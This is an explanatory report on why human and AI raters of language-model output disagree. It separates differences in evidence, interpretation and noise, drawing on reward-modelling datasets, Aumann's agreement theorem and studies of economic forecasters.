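# Why raters of AI output disagree: telling differences in evidence from differences in interpretation

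## Human feedback and the problem of disagreement

Human feedback is people's judgments of an AI system's output. Developers use it to train the system and to measure how well it works. A person reads an answer from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and records whether it is good, safe, or better than another answer. A second AI model now often does this job. The word *rater* covers both the person and the model.

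Raters often disagree. Sometimes one rater has information the other lacks, because they noticed it, looked it up or already knew it. Sometimes both have the same facts but interpret them differently. Sometimes a rater was tired and would have answered differently the next day. The verdicts look alike in all three cases, and the usual way of processing ratings discards much of the information that could distinguish these causes.

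### From ratings to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common way to collect ratings. The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale, such as five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, with no option for a tie. Other developers ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single answer, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In safety work, the rater often chooses between two labels, safe and unsafe.

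A reward model turns such choices into a number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score, the reward. The standard version uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose three out of four raters prefer A to B. The *probability* of a vote for A is 0.75. The *odds* are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1, and the *log odds* are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward minus B's equals the log odds, so a reward model that scored A 1.10 points above B would predict this split, and one that scored them equally would predict an even split.

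Developers train the reward model by showing it many pairs of answers and adjusting it so that the answers raters chose become more probable under the formula. They then have the AI system write new answers, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make high-scoring answers more likely. From then on, the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments, including on questions where the raters were split.

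By that stage the data usually no longer shows the disagreement. Careful projects collect several ratings per item, but the training step usually takes one label, normally a majority vote or an average. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how the chip maker NVIDIA did this for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is). If five raters gave +2, +2, +3, −2 and −3, the procedure would keep the three closest scores, average them and round the result to +2. That label doesn't show that two raters preferred the first answer. If the three closest scores span more than two points, the procedure drops the pair.

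Wang and colleagues say they dropped those pairs because either the task was too subjective or raters had missed something important. These are different explanations for the disagreement, but they drop the pair in either case.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise describes the standard pipeline as one reward model fitted to pooled judgments, and cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. Pooling also affects what the reward model learns. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on pooled helpfulness scores. The average gap it predicted between two answers was 1.57 points when raters had agreed, and still 1.34 when they had strongly preferred opposite answers. An AI system trained on these rewards is therefore pushed toward the higher-scoring answer nearly as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree.

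### How often raters disagree

Two qualified people comparing chatbot answers are about as likely to differ as to agree. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two screened experts and two crowdworkers labeled every pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, including cases where one chose a tie and the other chose a winner. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which no rater felt strongly and still found opposed preferences on 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset.

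Some of this disagreement is plain inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and picked the same side 68% of the time. The test was small, with only 75 comparisons, but it suggests that a fair share of the disagreement between two people would also appear if one person judged the same pairs twice. Inconsistency probably does not account for all of it. Jha also looked at the pairs on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, which carelessness could explain only if two people in the same group made the same mistake.

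AI judges disagree too. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs, and on average two models picked the same winner 74.0% of the time. Individual models are also inconsistent. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, three AI judges reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 45% of items. Narrower questions seem to reduce disagreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where raters only judged whether a reply broke a particular written rule, an AI judge and six people agreed on 86.7% of labels.

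Percentages like these can mislead when one label is rare, because raters who nearly always say "safe" will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore correct for chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives Cohen's kappa as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two raters each call 90% of items safe, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

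Agreement figures also depend on whether they are computed before or after cleaning the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.843 after removing outlying scores and the 10% of tasks with the widest spread. Zhang and colleagues kept every rater's helpfulness scores in the original HelpSteer2 and got 0.389.

### AI judges split where people split

Researchers usually measure disagreement on a single item by the *variance* of its ratings. If a share p of raters answer yes and the rest answer no, the variance is p(1 − p). It is 0 when all five of five raters say yes, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 when they split four to one, and at its maximum of 0.25 when a group splits evenly. Ni, Fan and colleagues use this measure in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) to test whether AI models can predict which items people will disagree on.

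Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that AI models disagree with one another more on texts that also divide people. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy, and drew 100 texts for each. Three doctoral students and 13 language models labelled the texts using the same written rules. They measured disagreement among the models as the chance that two models drawn at random, with replacement, give different labels (twice the variance). If two of the 13 models differ from the rest, this chance is 0.26. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three students gave the same label and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

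The students consulted only the text and the rules, so differences in what each had looked up cannot explain these splits. The remaining explanations are background knowledge, inconsistency, and ambiguity in the text or the rules. Nakamura and colleagues tested the rules by writing clearer definitions for one task and having everyone label the texts again. Alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students were also the paper's authors, so some of that gain may come from having written the new rules together.

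Judgments of AI output show signs of the same pattern as judgments of political texts. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and AI judges marked answers to riddles. Where two AI judges disagreed about whether an answer was right, two people disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the AI judges agreed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) shows a weaker version of the pattern. Five people rated each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. On a two-way label, an AI judge matched the most common human answer 80% of the time when three or four people gave it and 75.5% when only two did.

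So a split among AI judges is a useful warning that people will split too, but agreement among them is weaker evidence that the label is right. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three people did on how comprehensive an analysis was (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). Yet each AI judge's scores tracked the average human score only weakly.

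### Different evidence or a different reading

An invented example shows why labels alone cannot identify the cause of a disagreement. Three raters must decide whether an AI system's answer to a medical question contains a serious error. Before reading the answer, all three believe that one in five such answers does, so their *prior* probability of a serious error is 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4, log odds of −1.39).

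Ana looks up a study that the answer cites and finds that it does not exist. In her experience, invented citations are eight times as common in answers with serious errors as in sound ones. *Bayes' rule* updates a belief on new evidence by multiplying the prior odds by that ratio. Ana's odds that the answer has a serious error rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 0.67, so she marks it as wrong. In log odds the multiplication becomes a sum, −1.39 + 2.08 = 0.69, which makes log odds useful for measuring how far a piece of evidence moves someone.

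Ben never checked the citation, so his probability that the answer is bad stays at 0.2, and he passes it. Chloe checked it, but she thinks invented citations are only twice as common in bad answers as in good ones. Her odds rise to 2 to 4, a probability of 0.33, and she passes the answer too.

The vote is two to one for the answer, and Ben and Chloe gave the same label. If someone tells them both that the study does not exist, Ben changes his mind, assuming he interprets such evidence as Ana does, but Chloe does not change hers. Real raters differ in both evidence and interpretation. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to check facts on the internet, so two people judging the same pair may well have read different pages. Ni and colleagues write that annotators have different information sets and different value systems.

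Economists have studied the same problem using surveys of professional forecasters, in which a central bank or research institute regularly asks economists at banks, consultancies and universities to predict inflation, growth or unemployment. The American survey began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. The predictions differ every quarter, even though most of the relevant statistics are public. Some forecasters may have data that others lack, or may not have caught up with the latest release, or they may all have the same data but interpret it using different models of the economy. Economists wanted to know which explanation was right, partly because publishing more data should reduce disagreement caused by differences in data but may do little about disagreement caused by differences in models.

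The surveys suit the question because the same people forecast the same quantity repeatedly as news comes in, and the true figure eventually becomes known. Most raters of AI output judge an item once, and many items have no true figure. Researchers have so far tried only parts of the economists' approach on ratings, so much of what follows from it is still a proposal.

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Ben lacks evidence, so showing him the failed search should change his label. More evidence will not help with Chloe. If she and Ana understand the question differently, the instructions need a clearer rule, like the one Nakamura and colleagues wrote. If they understand it the same way but still weigh things differently, someone has to decide whose interpretation to use or build a reward model that keeps both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests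 one type of such model, which predicts a spread as well as an average.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about safety labels in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. Mistakes in the task call for training and quality control, vague policy wording calls for redrafting, and real differences in values call for deliberation, but a majority vote treats all three alike. A developer who mistook Ben's label for a legitimate difference of view and kept it would teach the reward model to be lenient about invented citations. A developer who wrongly attributed Chloe's label to ignorance might keep sending her documents she has already read.

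## Defining information, interpretation and noise

Ben differed from Ana only in what he knew, and Chloe differed from Ana only in how she read the evidence. Many pairs of raters differ in both ways. For these pairs, we need a model of how a rater reaches a verdict and a rule for working out how much of the disagreement comes from each difference.

### A model of a single rating

Ana's sum works for any number of pieces of evidence, each with its own positive or negative weight:

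log odds = prior + weight of evidence 1 + weight of evidence 2 + …

Suppose raters are judging whether some code is correct. If a rater thinks a failed test is about 20 times as likely when the code is wrong as when it is correct, that rater gives a failed test a weight of about −3, the natural logarithm of 1/20.

To turn log odds into a rating, a rater also needs a criterion and a threshold. The *criterion* is what the rater takes the question to mean. "Correct" might mean that the code works on ordinary inputs, or that it works on every input, including an empty file. The *threshold* is how sure the rater must be before saying yes. Someone who considers passing wrong code nine times as bad as rejecting correct code should pass code only when the odds that it is correct are above 9 to 1, a threshold of 2.2 in log odds. Someone who considers both mistakes equally bad should use a threshold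 of 0.

Finally there is noise, a random amount that shifts the log odds each time the rater makes a judgment.

Adding the weights is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the code is correct. If two tests fail because of the same bug, a rater who subtracts 3 for each has counted the bug twice. When evidence overlaps, the rater should weight each piece only by what it adds to the evidence already seen.

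For some questions, such as which of two poems is better, there may be no correct answer. The log odds can then describe how likely the rater is to choose one poem over the other, and the weights can describe how much each feature affects that choice. The arithmetic still works, but the weights can no longer be wrong.

### Two raters and a failed test

In an invented case, raters A and B judge whether code written by an AI system is correct. Both have a prior of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Both read a clear explanation that came with the code, but only B sees that the code failed a test.

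| Evidence | Who saw it | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | A and B | +1 | +0.5 |
| Failed test | B only | −2 (if A saw it) | −3 |

A's log odds that the code is correct are +1, a probability of 0.73. B's are 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, a probability of 0.08, so their log odds differ by 3.5.

If A then sees the failed test, A's rating drops to −1 and the gap shrinks to 1.5. By this calculation, the difference in information accounts for 2.0 of the original gap and the difference in interpretation for the remaining 1.5.

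We could instead hide the test from B. B would then rise to +0.5, leaving a gap of 0.5. By this method, information accounts for 3.0 and interpretation for 0.5.

Both calculations are right. The failed test contributes 2 points to the gap using A's weight and 3 using B's. One point of the gap exists only because B both saw the test and gives failed tests more weight than A does.

Economists often run into this problem when they divide a change among several causes. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result often depends on the order in which the analyst removes the causes. It recommends a method from game theory that, in its simplest form, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. Here there are two orders, so information gets (2.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.5 and interpretation gets (1.5 + 0.5)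 / 2 = 1.0. If the priors also differed and we treated them as a third cause, there would be six orders to average.

The averaged shares always add up to the whole gap, but averaging is a convention that splits the disputed point evenly because there is no better reason to assign it to one side than the other. A developer who wants to know how much the gap would shrink if A were shown the test should use 2.0. It seems best to report the results from both orders alongside the average, because the difference between them shows how much the answer depends on the convention.

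The share of the gap due to information also depends on the scale. In log odds, information accounts for 71% of the gap on average. In probabilities, the gap is 0.66 and information accounts for about 77% of it. If the raters give only yes-or-no labels with a threshold of 0, information seems to account for the whole gap, because A and B agree whenever both have seen the test or neither has. But they still interpret the evidence differently. With a lenient threshold of −2, A would pass the code and B would fail it on the same evidence.

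Raters can agree even when they differ in both evidence and interpretation. Suppose a sceptical rater starts at log odds of −2 and sees no test result, while a neutral rater starts at 0 and subtracts 2 after seeing a failed test. Both end at −2, but they will differ once the sceptic sees the result and lowers their own log odds.

### Adding noise

Noise makes single labels even harder to read. Suppose A and B have both seen the test, both use a threshold of 0, and each judgment includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A, at −1, would pass the code 16% of the time. B, at −2.5, would pass it less than 1% of the time. Their labels would differ in about 16% of attempts.

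If A judged the code twice, the two labels would differ 27% of the time. A would disagree with themselves more often than with B, because A is closer to the threshold. So, at least with yes-or-no labels, we can't measure an interpretation difference by subtracting a rater's disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with others. With repeated or graded judgments, we could estimate each rater's average log odds and compare those.

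Few projects collect repeated judgments from the same rater. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported checking whether raters agreed with themselves. When they asked one experienced annotator about such checks, the annotator replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done." *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a figure of around 25% for raters' inconsistency with themselves across four labelling tasks.

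*Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for using both agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings to separate real differences of view from error and ambiguity. This works for slips but not for misunderstood instructions, because a rater who has misunderstood them will probably make the same mistake next week and look like someone with a settled opinion.

### Should people with the same information agree?

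Calling what remains an interpretation difference assumes that reasonable people can have the same evidence and still disagree. Some economists and philosophers doubt this. Their best-known result is from Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proved that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other have common knowledge of them, even if they don't reveal their evidence.

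Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

It gets harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3, so hearing "2/3" no longer reveals the evidence behind it. The two may still differ after one exchange, but the theorem implies that their numbers will end up equal if they keep announcing updates. Bare ratings also hide the evidence behind them, since a 0.9 from someone who ran the code looks the same as a 0.9 from someone who skimmed it.

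Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely states, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. One person, Dana, learns whether the state is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4. The other, Eli, learns only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Dana's probability for the event is 1/2 and Eli's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Eli can't rule out state 3, where Dana would not know whether Eli's probability was 1/3 or 1. Eli therefore can't be sure that Dana knows Eli's probability, and they can go on disagreeing.

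Aumann's "prior" assigns a probability to every combination of facts and evidence, so it covers how often correct code fails a test as well as the starting belief about the item. People who share such a prior give every piece of evidence the same weight. Raters A and B both start at 0.5, but they do not share a prior in Aumann's sense, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Aumann describes a view he credits to the economist John Harsanyi, that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If that is right, every difference between careful raters ultimately comes from a difference in information. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do openly disagree. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic mistakes.

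Aumann's proof needs four assumptions that his short statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by the rules of probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that both update only on truths. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman shows that relaxing any one of these in a natural way also allows people with the same prior to go on disagreeing openly. He gives scientists after decades of debate and jurors after a long trial as examples of people who seem to do so rationally.

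If two raters still disagree after discussing an item, that is only weak evidence that they interpret it differently, because one may just doubt that the other reasons well. Showing both raters the underlying evidence is a better test than having them exchange verdicts.

### Why more shared evidence may not bring agreement

There is an older reason to expect agreement even between people with different priors. If each new piece of evidence moves both of them in the right direction, their log odds grow without limit, and a starting gap of 3 stops mattering because log odds of 50 and 53 both amount to certainty.

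Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) showed in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that this argument depends on people knowing what the evidence means. Suppose two raters read thousands of user reports to judge whether an AI system's medical advice is sound. They expect 70% of reports to be favourable if the advice is sound and 30% if it is not. But they also allow a one-in-ten chance, whether or not the advice is sound, that these percentages are reversed, perhaps because users resent sound advice and enjoy flattery. They find that 70% of the reports are favourable.

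Either the advice is sound and the reports are reliable, or the advice is unsound and the reports are backwards. The raters think reliable reports are nine times as likely as backwards ones, so the whole series multiplies the odds that the advice is sound by 9. A rater who began with a probability of 0.5 ends at 0.9, and one who began at 0.1 ends at 0.5. The ten-thousandth report doesn't change either rater's probability, because both already know that the share is 70%.

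The numbers are invented, but the general result has the same form:

final log odds = prior log odds + ln( f₁(ρ) / f₀(ρ) )

Here ρ is the long-run share of favourable reports. f₁(ρ) measures how strongly the rater expected that share if the advice were sound, and f₀(ρ) measures the same if it were not. The last term is finite when the rater considers every share possible in both cases. If two raters have the same expectations, the gap between their prior log odds stays the same. If their expectations differ, the gap can grow, and both can foresee this before the first report.

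These two people still disagree even though neither has private information and their beliefs are common knowledge. This doesn't contradict Aumann's agreement theorem, which assumes a common prior, because they started with different priors.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that two people may fail to agree even when both are almost sure what the evidence means. However small their doubt, some form of it leaves both nearly certain that they will end up far apart, while other forms still let them agree. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability a person assigns to a frequency falls as the frequency becomes more surprising. A normal distribution falls off fast enough to restore agreement, but a Pareto distribution, with its long tail, does not.

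In their example of doubt about evidence, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal help a candidate for promotion, but two thousand would make her question what she had heard.

These theorems concern ideal reasoners with unlimited evidence, while a rater sees a few documents. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubt is small, beliefs can become close and stay close for a long time before they separate. So the results give no reason to think that showing raters another test is pointless, but they do undercut the assumption that raters who still disagree after seeing a lot of evidence must have missed something.

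The same reports can move people's opinions in opposite directions. In Suen (2025), *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, each report equals the truth plus a constant bias plus random error. Averaging many reports removes the random error and leaves the sum of truth and bias, but can't show how much of that sum is bias. In Suen's example, a reader sees glowing news about a vaccine but lowers her opinion of it because she suspects that the outlet exaggerates most when a vaccine is poor. Suen calls this defiant learning.

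Some invented numbers show the effect. Two readers expect the vaccine to score 5 out of 10 and expect no bias, but the reports average 9. In this model each reader moves by a fraction K of the four-point surprise, where

K = (v + c) / (v + u + 2c).

v is the variance of the reader's belief about the vaccine, u is the variance of their belief about the bias, and c is the covariance between the two. Let v = 1 and u = 4 for both. A reader who sees no link between bias and quality has c = 0, so K = 0.2 and the estimate rises to 5.8. The suspicious reader has c = −1.5, so K = −0.25 and the estimate falls to 4.0. This happens even if the reports are perfectly honest.

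Raters A and B can move further apart without any such suspicion. Their gap would have been 0.5 before either saw the failed test, and it is 1.5 once both have seen it. The same evidence triples their disagreement, even though both move in the same direction.

### Where to draw the line in hard cases

*Background knowledge.* Suppose a pharmacist and a student read the same answer about a drug dose, and only the pharmacist knows the safe maximum. This report counts that as an information difference, because what a rater already knows is part of their evidence. Knowledge counts as information if someone could write it down and give it to the other rater, as they could with the safe maximum. If the pharmacist has a feeling, built up over twenty years, that an answer is somehow wrong, that counts as interpretation until they can put it into words. Harsanyi's view would treat the experience behind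 that feeling as information too. That may be right in principle, but nobody can give two raters the same experience for a rating task.

If a rater never opened the test log, the log is not part of their evidence, so the difference is one of information. If they read the log and dismissed it, the difference is one of interpretation, because they gave it zero weight. The label is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a developer would have to record what each rater opened or ask what the log contained. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines missing information more broadly, to include evidence that a forecaster saw but did not use. This definition suits someone who wants to know what went into a forecast, but it suits a developer less well, because reminding a rater to open the log will not help if they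 have already read it.

When instructions are unclear, two raters can read the same guidelines and take "correct" to mean different things. They then have different criteria, which is a difference in interpretation. If only one of them received the page that defines "correct", the difference is in information. A difference in criteria can also look like a difference in weights. B may take the failed test more seriously than A only because the test used an empty file and B thinks correct code must handle empty files. Asking each rater two separate questions, whether the code works on ordinary inputs and whether it works on all inputs, would reveal this. Where asking is impractical, models of each annotator's policy, like those of Oesterling and colleagues, may help.

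Values count as interpretation because they affect a rater's criterion and threshold. Two raters may both think some code has an 80% chance of being safe but label it differently because one fears an accident more. More evidence could put both past their thresholds and make them agree on that item, but their thresholds would still differ on the next one.

Researchers use the word "noise" in several ways. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) studied forecasts of events whose outcomes later became known, and they count as noise any variation that is unrelated to the outcome. In their example, someone must forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The forecaster hears the result of an irrelevant toss, mistakes it for one of the two, and gives a probability of 0.5 if it was heads or 0 if it was tails. Satopää and colleagues count this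 as noise, but it is not noise in the sense used here, because the same forecaster would give the same answer to the same report every time. Their definition also requires a known outcome, which most ratings of AI output lack.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that a project should resolve and "signal" for disagreement that it should preserve. Neither term indicates whether the rater would repeat the label.

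### How this compares with published taxonomies

Researchers have published many lists of reasons why annotators disagree, mostly for text such as social media posts. A common starting point is the 2015 "Triangle of Reference", which Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) describe in *From Disagreement to Understanding*. Its three sources of disagreement are ambiguous content, unclear guidelines and the annotators themselves. The annotator category includes background knowledge, beliefs and attention, so it combines information, interpretation and noise.

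The categories for missing context do not match the scheme here either. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that its targets have adopted for themselves. Whether a post containing one is hate speech depends on who wrote it. If only one of two raters recognises the writer, they have an information difference. If neither does and they guess differently, they have the same evidence and an interpretation difference. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic comments online, has a category for such guesses, "differences in inferred context". Naming the writer might settle either disagreement, so extra evidence can sometimes end an interpretation difference by making the guess unnecessary.

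*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed count. A linguist read 2,574 tweets that five crowdworkers had disagreed about when judging offensiveness, and assigned each disagreement a main reason. Subjectivity accounted for 66%, ambiguity such as sarcasm for 20%, missing information for 14% and sloppy work for under 1%. The last figure is probably so low because the crowdworkers had already passed strict quality control.

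The 66% is not a reliable measure of the share due to interpretation, because the linguist judged the tweets without knowing what the crowdworkers knew or thought. Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias largely from whether the topic was divisive, but people may also disagree about a divisive topic because they have read different things about it. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement, most often subjectivity combined with missing information. When a second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets, the two linguists agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59.

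Zhang and colleagues did the same for preferences between chatbot answers, using ten causes. Differences over length were the most common, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. That seems plausible for length but less clear for factual mistakes in the answers, which appeared in 14% and 24% of the disagreements. They note that such mistakes can be hard to detect and that raters may differ over how much they matter. The category includes both raters who missed a mistake, and so lacked information, and raters who saw it but gave it little weight, which is a difference in interpretation.

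Harvey and colleagues drew on 132 publications and ten interviews to list five sources of disagreement, and designed the list around remedies. The sources are error, ambiguity in the instructions, impossibility (the data do not settle the question), subjectivity and identity. Identity covers cases where the wrong kind of rater did the work, such as an AI model answering a question about human preferences. Xu and Jurgens sort causes into data, task and annotator factors, and separately classify variation as systematic or random. The distinction between systematic and random variation is the closest match to this report's distinction between noise and everything else.

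| Cause of the disagreement | Scheme used here | Harvey and colleagues | Sandri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip the rater would not repeat | Noise | Error | Sloppy annotation |
| Same instructions, understood differently | Interpretation (criterion) | Ambiguity | No category |
| Context that only some raters have | Information | No category | Missing information |
| Context that no rater has | Interpretation (different guesses) | Impossibility | Missing information |
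| Different values | Interpretation (criterion or threshold) | Subjectivity | Subjectivity |

Mistaking one cause of disagreement for another can hurt the raters as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, the next group of annotators would disagree just as much. Those managers could not have identified the cause with better categories alone. Jayaweera and Dorr, writing about tasks in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, found no established method for distinguishing disagreement caused by ambiguous content from disagreement caused by unclear guidelines or annotator behaviour.

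## Rating before and after everyone sees the same evidence

One way to find out why raters disagree is to show them all the same evidence and have them rate the output again. If they disagreed because some lacked information, their ratings should converge. If they interpret the evidence differently, a gap should remain and may grow. Economists worked out how to run this test on forecasters, who revise their predictions whenever new figures come out.

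### When one announcement moves people apart

Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, argued that stock traders interpret the same public announcement differently. People traded heavily around company announcements even when the share price hardly moved. This is hard to explain if they all interpreted the announcements in the same way, which was the assumption in most models of trading. To check their argument more directly, Kandel and Pearson looked at how brokerage analysts revised their forecasts of company earnings.

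Suppose one analyst expects a company to earn $2.00 a share and another expects $2.40. The company then publishes results. If both analysts think the results point to the same figure, each should move toward that figure without passing it. A figure of $2.20 would bring their estimates closer together, and a figure of $3.00 would move both up. But if the first analyst drops to $1.90 and the second rises to $2.60, no single figure explains both moves, because that figure would have to be both below $2.00 and above $2.40.

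This is one of two patterns that Kandel and Pearson counted as inconsistent with a shared interpretation, according to Manzan (2010), in *Differential Interpretation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The other is crossing over, when the more pessimistic analyst becomes the more optimistic one. If they pass each other because the pessimist moves up and the optimist moves down, they can't have taken the results to imply the same figure. If both move up and the pessimist overtakes the optimist, this is weaker evidence of different interpretations, because the pessimist may just have given the results more weight. Kandel and Pearson concluded that the analysts' revisions did not fit the assumption that they all interpreted the results identically.

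Kandel and Zilberfarb (1999), in *Differential interpretation of information in inflation forecasts*, reached the same conclusion about Israeli business executives. Their survey covered 1985, when Israel brought very high inflation under control. They treated this as a natural experiment because the executives had to form new beliefs about how inflation behaved.

Comparing pairs of forecasters catches only the more extreme differences in interpretation. Manzan points out that two people's forecasts can move closer together even when they interpret the news differently. Suppose a pessimist expects growth of 2%, an optimist expects 4%, and the latest published figure is 3%. The pessimist thinks the figure overstates growth and reads it as 2.5%, while the optimist thinks it understates growth and reads it as 3.5%. If each moves halfway to their own reading, they end at 2.25% and 3.75%. The gap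 has shrunk from 2 points to 1.5, so Kandel and Pearson's test doesn't flag the pair. If both had taken the 3% at face value, the gap would have shrunk to 1 point.

### A formula for what remains

To measure differences like this one, we need a rule for how people revise. The usual rule in this literature is a weighted average:

new view = λ × old view + (1 − λ) × reading

A person's *reading* is the estimate they would reach from the new evidence alone, such as the pessimist's 2.5%. λ (lambda) is the weight they give their old view. It is 1 for someone who ignores the new evidence and 0 for someone who relies on it entirely.

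A rater may have good reason to give new evidence little weight, such as already having a lot of evidence. Suppose two raters are estimating what share of the claims in a long AI-written report are correct. One has checked 10 claims and the other has checked 30. Both then receive reliable checks of 30 more claims. If every check counts equally, the first rater should give the old estimate a weight of 10/40, or 0.25, and the second should give it 30/60, or 0.5. These weights differ even though both raters interpret the new checks the same way.

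If all raters have the same λ, we can work out how much they should disagree after the new evidence. Multiplying every view by λ multiplies the variance by λ², so halving the distances between people divides the variance by four. The readings shrink in the same way, by (1 − λ)². If people's readings are unrelated to their old views, the two variances add up:

new variance = λ² × old variance + (1 − λ)² × interpretation variance

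The interpretation variance is the variance of the readings. It is zero if everyone thinks the new evidence points to the same place.

If the raters have different values of λ, there is a third part:

variance of λ × average squared distance between a person's old view and their reading

The λ in the first formula is then the average across raters. The third part is small when the evidence roughly confirms what raters already thought, because the weight they give it hardly matters. The third part can be large when the evidence surprises them, because some raters move most of the way toward what it suggests and others barely move.

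### What makes forecasters disagree

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng used this three-way split in *Evolution of Forecast Disagreement in a Bayesian Learning Model* (2008), a study of forecasts of economic growth. According to Manzan, they found that forecasters relied more on their prior beliefs when the date they were forecasting for was far off, and that as the date approached, they gave the news more weight and disagreed less.

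In the formula, each revision shrinks the old disagreement by a factor of λ², while each new piece of public news gives people something else to interpret differently. Differences in interpretation can therefore account for a growing share of the disagreement even as the total shrinks. *Learning and heterogeneity in GDP and inflation forecasts* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) applied a similar model to inflation as well as growth, with prior beliefs and interpretation as the two main sources of disagreement.

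The share of disagreement that comes from prior beliefs can reflect interpretation as well as information, because a forecaster's view two years ahead depends on both what they know and how they think the economy works. Patton and Timmermann (2010) argue that private information has limited value that far ahead, although that is when forecasters disagree most. Much of this early disagreement therefore probably comes from different models of the economy, which would count as interpretation in this report.

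The formula also assumes that people's readings are unrelated to their old views, and there is some evidence against this. Manzan used the American survey of professional forecasters from 1982 to 2007 and defined news as the gap between the latest published figure and a forecaster's previous prediction. For each forecaster, Manzan estimated the weight, which is how strongly their revisions followed the news, and the *lean*, which is whether they routinely treated the published figures as too high or too low.

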